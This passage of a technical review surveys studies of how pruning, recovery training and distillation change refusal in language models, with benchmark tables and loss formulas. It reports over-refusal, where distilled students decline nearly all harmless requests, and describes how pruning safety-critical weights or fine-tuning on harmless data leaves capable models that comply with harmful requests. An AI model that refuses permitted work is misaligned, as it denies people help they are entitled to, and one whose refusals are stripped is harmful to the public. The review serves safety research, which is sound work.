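Here p_t and q_t are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token t, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. In the earlier three-word example, the probability of starting with "Sorry" is 0.90 for the aligned teacher and 0.30 for Student X. The average m is 0.60 for "Sorry", 0.225 for "Sure" and 0.175 for "Here", which gives D = 0.205. For Student Y, which usually refuses, D is 0.010. D never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, so the penalty stays limited even when teacher and student differ sharply. Forward KL, by contrast, grows without limit as the student's probability for a likely token approaches zero.

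### Results after removing layers

The last column averages eight tests. Four of them use grades from 1 to 10, which the researchers multiply by ten.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 75.0 | 6.95 | 75.2 |
| Pruned, no training | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.09 | 5.7 |
| SFT on reference answers | 25.9 | 26.8 | 1.59 | 21.2 |
| SFT on teacher answers | 32.8 | 29.9 | 2.10 | 28.6 |
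| Token-level distillation on fixed text | 29.3 | 29.3 | 2.36 | 30.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 62.7 | 43.9 | 4.28 | 48.5 |

On-policy distillation recovers about two-thirds of the original's average, or 62% after subtracting 5.0 from both scores. A model that fails everything still averages 5.0, because the lowest grade is 1, so the paper's headline ninefold improvement over the unrepaired model means little. Two more passes through the data raised the average to 55.4. On-policy distillation also scored highest on Qwen3-8B, with 42.8 against 31.9 for SFT on teacher answers.

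The size of the on-policy student's lead is harder to interpret. The researchers matched prompts and training steps, but this student wrote eight answers to each prompt, so it trained on more text and used more computing time. The two forms of distillation also used different divergences. Part of the 18-point gap between the two methods may come from these differences rather than from who wrote the text the student trained on.

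Multiple-choice tests reverse the ranking of the methods. The original model averaged 76.7 on four of these tests, compared with 74.9 for SFT on reference answers, 74.4 for token-level distillation and 67.6 for on-policy distillation. A developer who relied on such tests would pick a method that leaves the model much worse at writing answers. SFT followed by on-policy distillation scored 76.8, about the same as the original.

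Training on the student's own text does not help without detailed feedback. The researchers also tried two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which reward the student only when its final answer is correct. After training on mathematics and code prompts, the 4B model scored 0.0 on GSM8K with PPO and 0.9 with GRPO, compared with 58.7 for on-policy distillation on the same prompts. The pruned model rarely produced a correct answer, so it received almost no reward to learn from.

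On-policy distillation wastes training time when the student's answers fall into loops. On a set of 192 prompts, 84% of the pruned model's answers ended in a repeating loop. Once a loop starts, the teacher also predicts that it will continue, so those tokens give the student almost no training signal. The short-to-long schedule that gives the method its name limits the length of answers while loops are common and raises the limit later. Training took 8.5 hours with the schedule and 35.9 hours with a fixed limit of 8,192 tokens, and the average scores were within two points. The recovery therefore comes from on-policy distillation, and the schedule makes it faster.

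### Width-only and hybrid pruning

Most of the experiments in *ShortOPD* involve removing whole layers, but one set covers width pruning and a hybrid that narrows the model and drops three layers. The table gives average scores on the same eight tests. The original models averaged 74.6 (4B) and 75.2 (8B) under the settings used here.

| Model and cut | Parameters removed | Pruned | Token-level distillation on fixed text | On-policy distillation | Retention after on-policy distillation |
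|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, width only | 29.5% | 17.2 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 69% |
| 4B, hybrid | 29.4% | 19.7 | 46.2 | 55.2 | 74% |
| 8B, width only | 21.0% | 19.7 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 78% |
| 8B, hybrid | 21.2% | 16.2 | 48.7 | 56.7 | 75% |

On-policy distillation again outperforms distillation on fixed text, but by 6 to 9 points instead of 18. Distillation on fixed text works much better here than after layer removal. One likely reason is that the width-pruned and hybrid models start out less damaged, so the text they write is closer to the training data. A developer who prunes width therefore has less to gain from on-policy distillation, which takes more compute.

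On MT-Bench, the width-pruned 4B model rose from 2.02 to 4.67, while the original scored 6.92. The study includes neither IFEval nor a refusal test, so MT-Bench is its closest measure of alignment. It also lacks a pruned base model trained in the same way for comparison, so its scores cannot distinguish what survived in the weights from what the model relearned from the teacher.

### ReCal: pruning with recovery in mind

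Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RECAL*, leave the recovery training alone and change which neurons the developer cuts. They prune only MLP neurons, removing about 25% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their method starts with a trial copy, which they prune using an ordinary score. The original and the trial copy then read the same answers, written by the original, and the forward KL between their predictions gives the damage d_t at each token. Each token receives a weight equal to its share of the damage in that answer:

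w_t = d_t / Σ_u d_u

Jiang and colleagues then score the neurons again on the intact original, counting each token's activations according to its weight, and use the new scores for the final pruning. This pruning can keep neurons that were removed from the trial copy.

Suppose an answer has four tokens with damage 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. Their weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. Ordinary scoring would give each token 0.25, so a neuron active only on the fourth token now counts more than three times as much. This reweighting matters because the damage is very uneven, with a fifth of the tokens in the 8B model accounting for about 82% of it.

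The method could protect neurons that matter only for refusal, which calibration on ordinary text tends to miss. But Jiang and colleagues calibrated on math, code, science and instruction-following, so any protection of refusal would be accidental. They did not test refusal and state that their recovery gains do not establish safety.

Reweighted scoring has a large benefit for mathematics. On three years of AIME, an American competition, the original 8B model averaged 61.4%. Immediately after pruning, the reweighted version scored 25.7% and the version with ordinary scoring 2.2%. After SFT on teacher answers and on-policy distillation, they scored 48.5% and 41.7%, respectively. The reweighted version was calibrated on the teacher's answers and the ordinary version on prompts, so the choice of text may account for some of the gain.

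After recovery, the student's predictions still differ most from the teacher's on the tokens that pruning damaged most. Many answers also run until they reach the 20,480-token limit. With one pruning score, this happened to 79% of the 8B model's AIME answers, even with reweighting.

### Instruction-following after recovery

Jiang and colleagues also report IFBench, scored as the percentage of individual instructions obeyed.

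| Model and scoring | Original | After pruning | After SFT | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary | 23.0 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 8B, reweighted | 23.0 | 20.1 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| 4B, ordinary | 34.3 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| 4B, reweighted | 34.3 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 28.8 |

Recovery training nearly doubled the reweighted 8B model's AIME score but lowered its IFBench score. Instruction-following prompts made up about a quarter of the training mixture, so a lack of such prompts does not explain the drop. Reweighting also lowered the final IFBench score in all eight comparisons across two models and four pruning scores.

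In the end, the 8B model retained 80% of its original IFBench score and the 4B retained 84%. These figures look better than they are because IFBench, like IFEval, has a high floor. Three other pruned versions of the 8B model scored zero on programming and almost zero on AIME, yet still followed 16.0% to 16.9% of the IFBench instructions. The recovered 8B model's 18.3% is closer to those scores than to the original's 23.0%.

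Recovery looks somewhat better on IFEval, the easier test. Dhoka and colleagues retrained their four layer-pruned models on answers written by the unpruned originals. Before retraining, the pruned models retained 20% to 66% of the originals' IFEval scores. This range rose to 58% to 71% after a million tokens of retraining, and to 59% to 77% after 4.48 million. The training prompts included checkable constraints similar to those in IFEval, so these figures may overstate how well the models follow other instructions.

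*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a closer return to the original score in an unpruned model. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, and the model's IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% chat data was mixed into the training, the score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the score to 83%, while accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

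An earlier aligned version of a model can therefore restore instruction-following lost in later training. But in this case only six points had been lost, and distillation regained four. The company does not report distilling from the version that had fallen to 45%, a test that would be more like repairing a pruned model.

The same work suggests that SFT itself can erode instruction-following. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, its IFEval score still fell. Thinking Machines attributes this to each small batch of answers differing slightly from the model's average behaviour, so that the updates gradually move the model away from where it started. In on-policy distillation, by this explanation, the fixed teacher keeps bringing the model back. The 4B models in the IFBench table fit this explanation, because their scores fell during SFT and rose during on-policy distillation,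 but the 8B models' scores did the opposite.

### What the recovery prompts leave out

*ShortOPD* repeated on-policy distillation, leaving out one of the three types of prompt each time. It replaced the missing prompts with more of the other two types to keep the amount of training the same.

| Recovery prompts | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 62.7 | 43.9 | 4.28 |
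| No mathematics | 8.0 | 28.7 | 2.94 |
| No code | 58.5 | 0.6 | 3.99 |
| No general instructions | 54.2 | 48.2 | 3.15 |

Without mathematics prompts, the student did not regain most of its lost mathematical ability, and without code prompts it could write almost no working programs. The teacher had both abilities, but on-policy distillation corrects the student only on the text it writes during training, and a student given no programming tasks writes little code for the teacher to correct.

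This suggests that refusal may not return unless the recovery data include harmful prompts, though the study did not measure refusal. But refusal might transfer more easily than programming does, because a refusal is short and doesn't require a long chain of correct steps. Chat quality did partly transfer, since the model trained without general instructions rose from 1.09 on MT-Bench before recovery to 3.15 after it.

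Dhoka and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used SFT on the original model's answers rather than on-policy distillation, and divided the training tokens among six pools of prompts, one of which mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after a million tokens of training. The two approximate figures are calculated from the combined safety scores.

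| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% |
| Retrained, equal share for each pool | about 99% | 59% |
| Retrained, shares set by how far each ability fell | about 68% | 9% |
| Retrained, nothing from the safety pool | 50% | 6% |

When the safety pool had an equal share of the training mixture, its roughly 170,000 tokens were enough to restore refusal to the original level, along with the original's severe over-refusal. Without the safety pool, the model refused half of the unsafe prompts. The four pruned models had refused between 29% and 51% before retraining, so this version regained less than a third of the refusal lost to pruning, and possibly none. The mixtures also differed in their shares of the other pools, but a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, showed a similar pattern. It refused 75% of unsafe prompts after training with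 equal shares and 43% after training with a mixture chosen to maximise predicted recovery across all the tests.

In these small models, refusal returned mainly when the retraining included the original model's answers to harmful prompts. A developer who retrains a pruned model only on mathematics, code and ordinary chat could restore most of its visible usefulness and still release a model that refuses harmful prompts far less often than the original.

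## Experiments on whether distillation passes on refusal

Pruning damages a model before recovery training begins, which makes it hard to tell how distillation itself affects refusal. Other researchers have distilled larger models into small unpruned ones, so any change in refusal comes from the training. Most of these student models were already aligned, so the experiments show whether distillation strengthens or weakens existing refusal but provide little evidence about whether it can create refusal in a base model.

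Most of the studies report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. The papers call this the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the model helped. The tests vary widely in difficulty, so rates are comparable only within the same test.

### Distillation on harmless tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used three pairs of aligned models. The teachers were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the students were smaller models from the same families. The training data consisted of about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers, from a dataset called Dolly. The loss gave equal weight to SFT on the reference answers and to matching the teacher's probabilities:

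L = ½ L_SFT + ½ KL(teacher‖student)

The main variable was the prompt template, the format in which the model receives a request. Aligned models normally receive requests in a chat template, which surrounds the user's words with special markers that show who is speaking and where the reply should start. The alternative was a plain format with ordinary headings for the instruction and the response. Budathoki and colleagues trained students in each format, then tested them all with the chat template.

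The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance on two tests. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The HarmBench test used 320 harmful behaviours, with five prompts for each. Each test has its own judge model.

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format | SFT only, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
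| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in the chat format raised harmful compliance in all six rows, and more than tripled it for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Llama on HarmBench. The students still refused most blunt requests. On AdvBench, a simpler test, they complied with 4% to 6% of requests after chat-format distillation, compared with 0% to 3% before.

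Distillation itself is probably not the main cause. SFT on the same harmless data, with no teacher, did about as much damage as distillation did to Qwen on both tests and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Llama's HarmBench score is the main exception, but it depends on the loss function. When Budathoki and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL, Llama's harmful compliance after chat-format distillation fell from 39.8% to 26.6%, close to the 22.5% for SFT.

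The students also scored higher on the study's measure of usefulness, ROUGE-L, which scores how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference answer. The Llama student's average over four instruction sets rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with chat-format distillation. Some of this gain may come from learning the style of the reference answers. On one of the four sets, Vicuna, all three students scored slightly lower after chat-format distillation.

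The teachers may have contributed to the loss of refusal. The main text describes them as standard aligned models, but an appendix calls them fine-tuned, and their scores support the appendix. The Llama teacher averaged 30.4 on ROUGE-L, close to the 30.3 of the 8B model after chat-format SFT and well above the 20.2 of the unmodified model. In Gemma 2 9B, SFT of this kind raised harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. The Gemma student may therefore have learned from a teacher that had already lost much of its refusal. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) warns that such a loss can spread through harmless training data.

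The follow-up experiment by Budathoki and colleagues does not clearly support their conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. The Gemma student's harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Both figures are below the 19.2% for plain-format distillation. Compliance rose to 51.4% only when both models used the chat template.

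They also suggest training in the plain format and releasing the model with the chat template. This protects the model less than the table implies. With plain prompts, compliance with SORRY-Bench requests rose from 19.9% for the original Gemma model to 41.0% for the student trained in the plain format. It rose from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. Some of the damage had moved to the plain format, which the main tests did not cover, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose the format.

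### Refusal geometry and the LoRA limit

To look for changes inside the students, Budathoki and colleagues measured what they call refusal geometry. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction:

r = (m_harm − m_safe) / ‖m_harm − m_safe‖

They then compared each student before and after distillation in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how far the direction has turned, with 1 meaning it has not turned. The projection gap is the distance between the two averages along the direction, so a smaller gap means the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less strongly.

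After chat-format distillation, the cosine similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Gemma's projection gap fell from 369 to 176. After plain-format distillation, the similarity was at least 0.97 in all three students and the gaps barely changed. However, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, as did the training data, so some of the shift may reflect the students' familiarity with those prompts.

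Preserving the geometry does not guarantee that a student will keep refusing harmful requests either. The plain-format Llama student had a similarity of 0.97 and a slightly larger gap than before, yet its harmful compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8%.

All of these runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

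The matrices B and A are narrow, so they contain far fewer parameters than W₀. Budathoki and colleagues expect training all the weights to have a similar effect, possibly of a different size, but did not test this. This matters because developers often update all the weights when repairing a pruned model.

### Distillation of a safe teacher's refusals

Training on a safe model's answers to harmful prompts can weaken refusal, even though it should strengthen it. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They trained three aligned students on these answers, using SFT with LoRA, and tested them on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, some of them absent from the training data.

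GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). It was somewhat stricter than human readers: in a sample of 300 answers, it labelled 150 unsafe and they labelled 136. The teacher complied with 3.1% of the prompts. The table gives harmful compliance and GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Student | Measure | Before | Trained on all teacher answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
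|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful compliance | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful compliance | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful compliance | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

The increase for Llama is not statistically significant. Over four training runs, its harmful compliance ranged from 11.7% to 13.9% and averaged about 12.4%. In three of those runs, the student gave fewer safe answers than the original model because more of its answers were invalid. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across five runs each. Harmful compliance also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama 2 13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 12B.

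Zhang and colleagues first blame the training data. Many of o1-mini's answers discussed a sensitive topic at length within safe limits instead of briefly refusing, and a student might learn from them to engage with such topics without learning where to stop. A separate model classified 33% of the answers as "boundary" cases of this kind, 57% as simple refusals and 10% as neither. When students trained only on the simple refusals (last column of the table), harmful compliance fell below its original level for Llama and Qwen, and the increase for Gemma was less than half as large.

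This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the boundary cases. The simple-refusal data also left out answers from the "neither" group in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. The data had 43% fewer examples too, so the students received less training.

Their second explanation is that distillation amplifies a teacher's flaws, so a teacher that gives a few unsafe answers produces a student that gives many. No experiment tested this separately. Gemma's harmful compliance more than doubled even when it trained only on simple refusals, so unsafe teacher answers are probably not the whole cause, unless the classifier missed many of them.

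Zhang and colleagues give most weight to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites earlier learning, and cite the drop in GSM8K scores. But training Llama and Qwen only on simple refusals reduced their mathematical ability about as much and made them safer, so a loss of general ability does not have to bring a loss of refusal. Forgetting could still explain the rest of Gemma's increase.

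The use of LoRA does not explain the result, because harmful compliance was similar when Gemma was fully trained (19.8%) and when it was trained with LoRA (21.6%). A larger limitation is that the study did not measure over-refusal. Students trained only on refusals might also learn to decline harmless requests, and the GSM8K scores show only that they still answer mathematics questions.

### On-policy distillation and over-refusal

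In the experiments so far, the students trained on answers written by others. In on-policy distillation, where the student writes them itself, the effect on refusal depends on how the loss compares it with the teacher. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, analysed two versions. The token-level version compares the two models' next-token probabilities separately at each position, as *ShortOPD* did. The sequence-level version compares the probabilities of whole answers:

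L_seq = average over student answers y of ln[ π_student(y | x) / π_teacher(y | x) ]

This is the reverse KL divergence over complete answers. It makes the first word of an answer responsible for every disagreement that follows. Training can therefore favour a first word that the teacher considers unlikely, as long as the two models agree on how to continue after it. Strauss and colleagues call this future agreement bias. They prove that, at each position, the sequence-level loss pushes the student as if it were learning from an altered teacher:

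altered probability of v ∝ π_teacher(v) · exp(−D(v))

Here v is a possible next token and D(v) is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' continuations after v. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a teacher starts a refusal with probability 0.175 and a helpful answer with probability 0.825. Refusals are short and formulaic, so D might be 1 after a refusal begins and 5 after a helpful answer begins. Multiplying each probability by e^(−D) gives 0.175 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.064 for refusal and 0.825 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.0056 for a helpful answer. After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the student learns from a teacher that refuses 92% of the time.

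The same thing happened in practice. Strauss and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B student with a Qwen3-8B teacher on about 6,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. Some requests were direct and others disguised in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. During training, they repeatedly tested the student on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

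The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. After training with the sequence-level loss, the student refused nearly all requests, both harmless and harmful, and its overall accuracy at telling them apart got worse. With the token-level loss, the student moved towards the teacher on both measures, refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. This held for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

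Letting the models reason before answering delayed the over-refusal but did not prevent it. With reasoning, the teacher refused 7.5% of harmless requests, while the sequence-level student eventually refused nearly all of them. In one example, the student reasoned that a question about removing computer viruses was safe but still refused to answer it.

The results were similar for a Gemma 3 4B student with a 27B teacher. The student refused 19.5% of harmless requests before training, and the teacher refused 12%. Sequence-level training again made the student refuse nearly everything, while token-level training reduced over-refusal.

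Every prompt in these experiments told the model to refuse if it considered the request unsafe, and the wording of that instruction had a large effect. With the prompt used for Qwen, the Gemma teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and its student 10%, so a student that matched its teacher would have refused more harmless requests than before. Strauss and colleagues chose a different prompt for Gemma to avoid this. The results therefore show that token-level distillation can pass on a teacher's judgement about when to refuse, but not how the students behave without the instruction.

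The choice of divergence could matter more for a pruned student that has almost stopped refusing. The strength with which training raises a token's score, for a given preceding text, is

forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

reverse KL: q(v) · [ ln(p(v)/q(v)) + KL(q‖p) ]

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Suppose there are only two possible first words, and the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. The push is 0.899 with forward KL and 0.009 with reverse KL, about a hundred times weaker. Strauss and colleagues prove that Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar weakness.

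They confirmed the difference on a programming task that required function names the student had rarely or never seen. The student learned the names quickly with forward KL but struggled with reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. The students in the safety experiments already refused some requests, so this weakness had less chance to appear. Nobody in these studies tested for it in a student that had lost its refusals, but forward KL, or a mixture that includes it, looks like the safer choice for such a model.

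Two other studies favour on-policy training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a teacher that learned safe behaviour during its first stage of training, and an ordinary student of the same size, SmolLM2-1.7B. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's robustness. Distillation on the teacher's own text sometimes left the student less robust than ordinary safety training would have. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher to refuse nearly everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The on-policy students did not show this over-refusal, so a student does not have to copy all of its teacher's refusals.

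### Distilling safety reasoning

A student can also learn the reasoning behind a refusal. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a two-stage method for teaching this reasoning to small models. The students were aligned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B.

In the first stage, the teacher receives 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a written safety policy for that category of harm. It writes its reasoning and then an answer. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, removes examples with harmful answers. The student trains by SFT on the remaining reasoning and answers but never sees the policies, so it has to learn to apply them from these examples.

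After this stage, the student reasons about almost every request, which makes it slow, so the second stage teaches it when to reason. Shi and colleagues tried 10,000 disguised harmful prompts on the original student to find which kinds it failed to refuse. They then trained the student on 1,500 of these prompts with reasoning, and on 1,000 plain harmful prompts and 1,750 ordinary tasks with direct answers.

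The experiments compared EASE with two alternatives. Refusal training used the same harmful prompts and final answers as EASE, but without the reasoning. Deliberative alignment, an earlier method, trains the model to reason about every request. The table shows harmful compliance in percent, as judged by Llama Guard. WildJailbreak consists of disguised harmful prompts, and WildChat of malicious requests that real users sent to ChatGPT.

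| Student | Test | Original | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | WildJailbreak | 42.8 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | WildChat | 32.2 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | WildJailbreak | 46.7 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | WildChat | 29.2 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | WildJailbreak | 32.5 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | WildChat | 40.3 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 8.4 |

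All three methods made the students safer, and reasoning helped more than refusals alone. EASE's lead over deliberative alignment is clearest on WildJailbreak, but EASE's second training stage used prompts from the same collection. On WildChat, the two methods were nearly equal for both Qwen students.

The first stage seems to account for most of the safety gain. Without the second stage, the smallest student's harmful compliance rate on WildJailbreak was 6.5%, slightly lower than the 6.9% with both stages. The second stage mainly saved time by cutting the average answer on a commonsense test from 272 tokens to 31. Mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed within about two points of the originals.

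Llama Guard filtered the training data, identified the students' weaknesses and judged the final answers. Any harmful content it fails to recognize could be missed at all three steps, so the true rates of harmful answers may be higher. Shi and colleagues also did not test over-refusal. Ordinary tasks triggered no safety reasoning, which is reassuring, but those tasks did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

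Shi and colleagues compared ordinary aligned models as teachers with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and with smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The 14B distilled model taught the 1.5B student better than R1 did, even though R1 was the strongest model. They suggest that a small student cannot follow the reasoning of a much more capable teacher. The 7B distilled model did worse. It sometimes answered harmful requests, and its students remained less safe even after the filter had removed those answers.

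These results rank the R1-distilled models as teachers. They don't show whether learning R1's reasoning made those models less safe than the Qwen models they started from, because Shi and colleagues did not compare them directly.

### Distilling preferences

Preference distillation gives the student information about which answers are worse as well as which are better. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, start with a teacher that has been through SFT and make a second copy that has also been through DPO. The difference between the two copies shows what preference training changed. For each possible next token v, this difference is

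A(v) = β ln[ π_DPO(v) / π_ref(v) ]

where π_DPO is the teacher after DPO and π_ref is the teacher before it. The method, called ADPA, has the student write answers and then trains it to give more probability to tokens with a high A. It adds an SFT loss on good answers so that the student does not lose its basic abilities.

The three-word example from earlier shows how this could teach refusal. Suppose DPO raised the teacher's probability of "Sorry" from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowered those of "Sure" and "Here" from 0.20 to 0.05 each. With β set to 1, A is 0.41 for "Sorry" and −1.39 for the other two. The average A is −0.85 for Student X, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.30, and 0.05 for Student Y, which gives it 0.80. Training raises this average, so it would move X towards refusing.

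Gao and colleagues tested the method with a Llama 3.1 8B teacher and a Llama 3.2 1B student. The student scored 3.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench before preference training. DPO alone and ordinary distillation each raised this to 3.40, and ADPA raised it to 3.88. A version that first trained the student to match the DPO teacher on both good and bad answers reached 4.02, still far below the teacher's 6.26. Without the earlier teacher copy for comparison, a 1.8-billion-parameter student scored 3.78 instead of 4.12.

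These measure helpfulness, and the main experiments did not test refusal. Like DPO, ADPA could teach refusal only if the training included harmful requests.

### Conditions under which refusal passed on

Whether the training data included harmful prompts mattered a great deal. Budathoki and colleagues trained only on harmless tasks, and refusal generally weakened under both SFT and distillation. In the studies where refusal clearly improved, the students trained on harmful requests. But Zhang and colleagues also trained their three students on harmful requests, and two became less safe, so other conditions must matter as well.

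The closest comparison is the refusal training in the EASE study, which also used SFT on a teacher's written answers to harmful prompts. It lowered harmful compliance in all three students. Shi and colleagues had filtered out harmful answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues at first kept everything o1-mini wrote. Two of Zhang and colleagues' students became safer once the data contained only simple refusals. Clean refusals therefore seem to explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

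The students also differed in how often they complied with harmful prompts before training. Those in the EASE study originally complied with 33% to 47% of WildJailbreak prompts. Gemma 2 2B complied with only 5% of MultiJail prompts before Zhang and colleagues trained it, so training could lower its compliance only slightly but could raise it a lot. The tests are not equally hard, but the pattern also fits the pruned models of Dhoka and colleagues, which had lost many of their refusals and regained them through SFT on their original models' answers. Distilled refusals may therefore help a pruned model more than an intact one.

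On-policy training helped when the loss compared the student and teacher token by token. The student trained with a sequence-level loss on the same balanced mixture of harmful and harmless prompts still refused nearly everything, so balancing the data did not make up for an unsuitable loss.

The student's remaining knowledge of refusal may limit what distillation can teach it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses as teacher a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction to refuse harmful requests. The gains were larger when the instruction changed more of the copy's answers, and according to the paper, models whose safety knowledge has been overwritten may benefit less. A heavily pruned model could have the same problem if it served as its own teacher, but the unpruned original could still show it when to refuse.

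## Studies of where aligned behaviour sits in the network

How much a pruned model still refuses depends partly on which parts of the original network produced refusal. If refusal depended evenly on the whole network, pruning would weaken it at about the same rate as the model's other abilities. But if it depended on a small group of units, removing that group would leave a capable model that rarely refuses. Researchers have looked for such a group by removing parts of aligned models and measuring which behaviours fail.

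### Safety-critical weights

This line of work began with Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, an aligned model, and scored each weight on how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They counted a weight as safety-critical if it ranked high on the first score but not the second. The paper calls these single weights "neurons", although a neuron usually has thousands of weights.

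Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of the model's weights were safety-critical. Without them, the 7B model refused almost no harmful requests, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. They also split each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of these were safety-critical.

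Guessing on these six tests would score about 0.375, so a model with an accuracy of 0.50 has kept only about 60% of its ability beyond guessing. One of the rank experiments gives cleaner evidence, because accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the model failed to refuse 71% of plain harmful requests. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so some of these answers may have been useless rather than harmful.

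Refusal depends mostly on abilities that a model also uses for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so damaging its general understanding also impairs refusal.

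Width pruning removes whole neurons, so a developer can protect refusal by choosing neurons carefully only if the safety-critical weights are clustered in some of them. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, each MLP neuron has 12,288 weights. If the safety-critical 3% were spread evenly, every neuron would contain about 370 of them.

### Safety-critical neurons and the superficial safety hypothesis

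Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for safety-critical units at the level of whole neurons and channels. They hypothesise that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge, so safety alignment only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing the request, and to give a few standard refusals. This two-way choice should need few units.

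Li and Kim first compared a model's internal activations after a harmful request with its activations after the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a harmful answer. In aligned models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal, while in versions without safety training they were closer to those for the harmful answer. Li and Kim consider this consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

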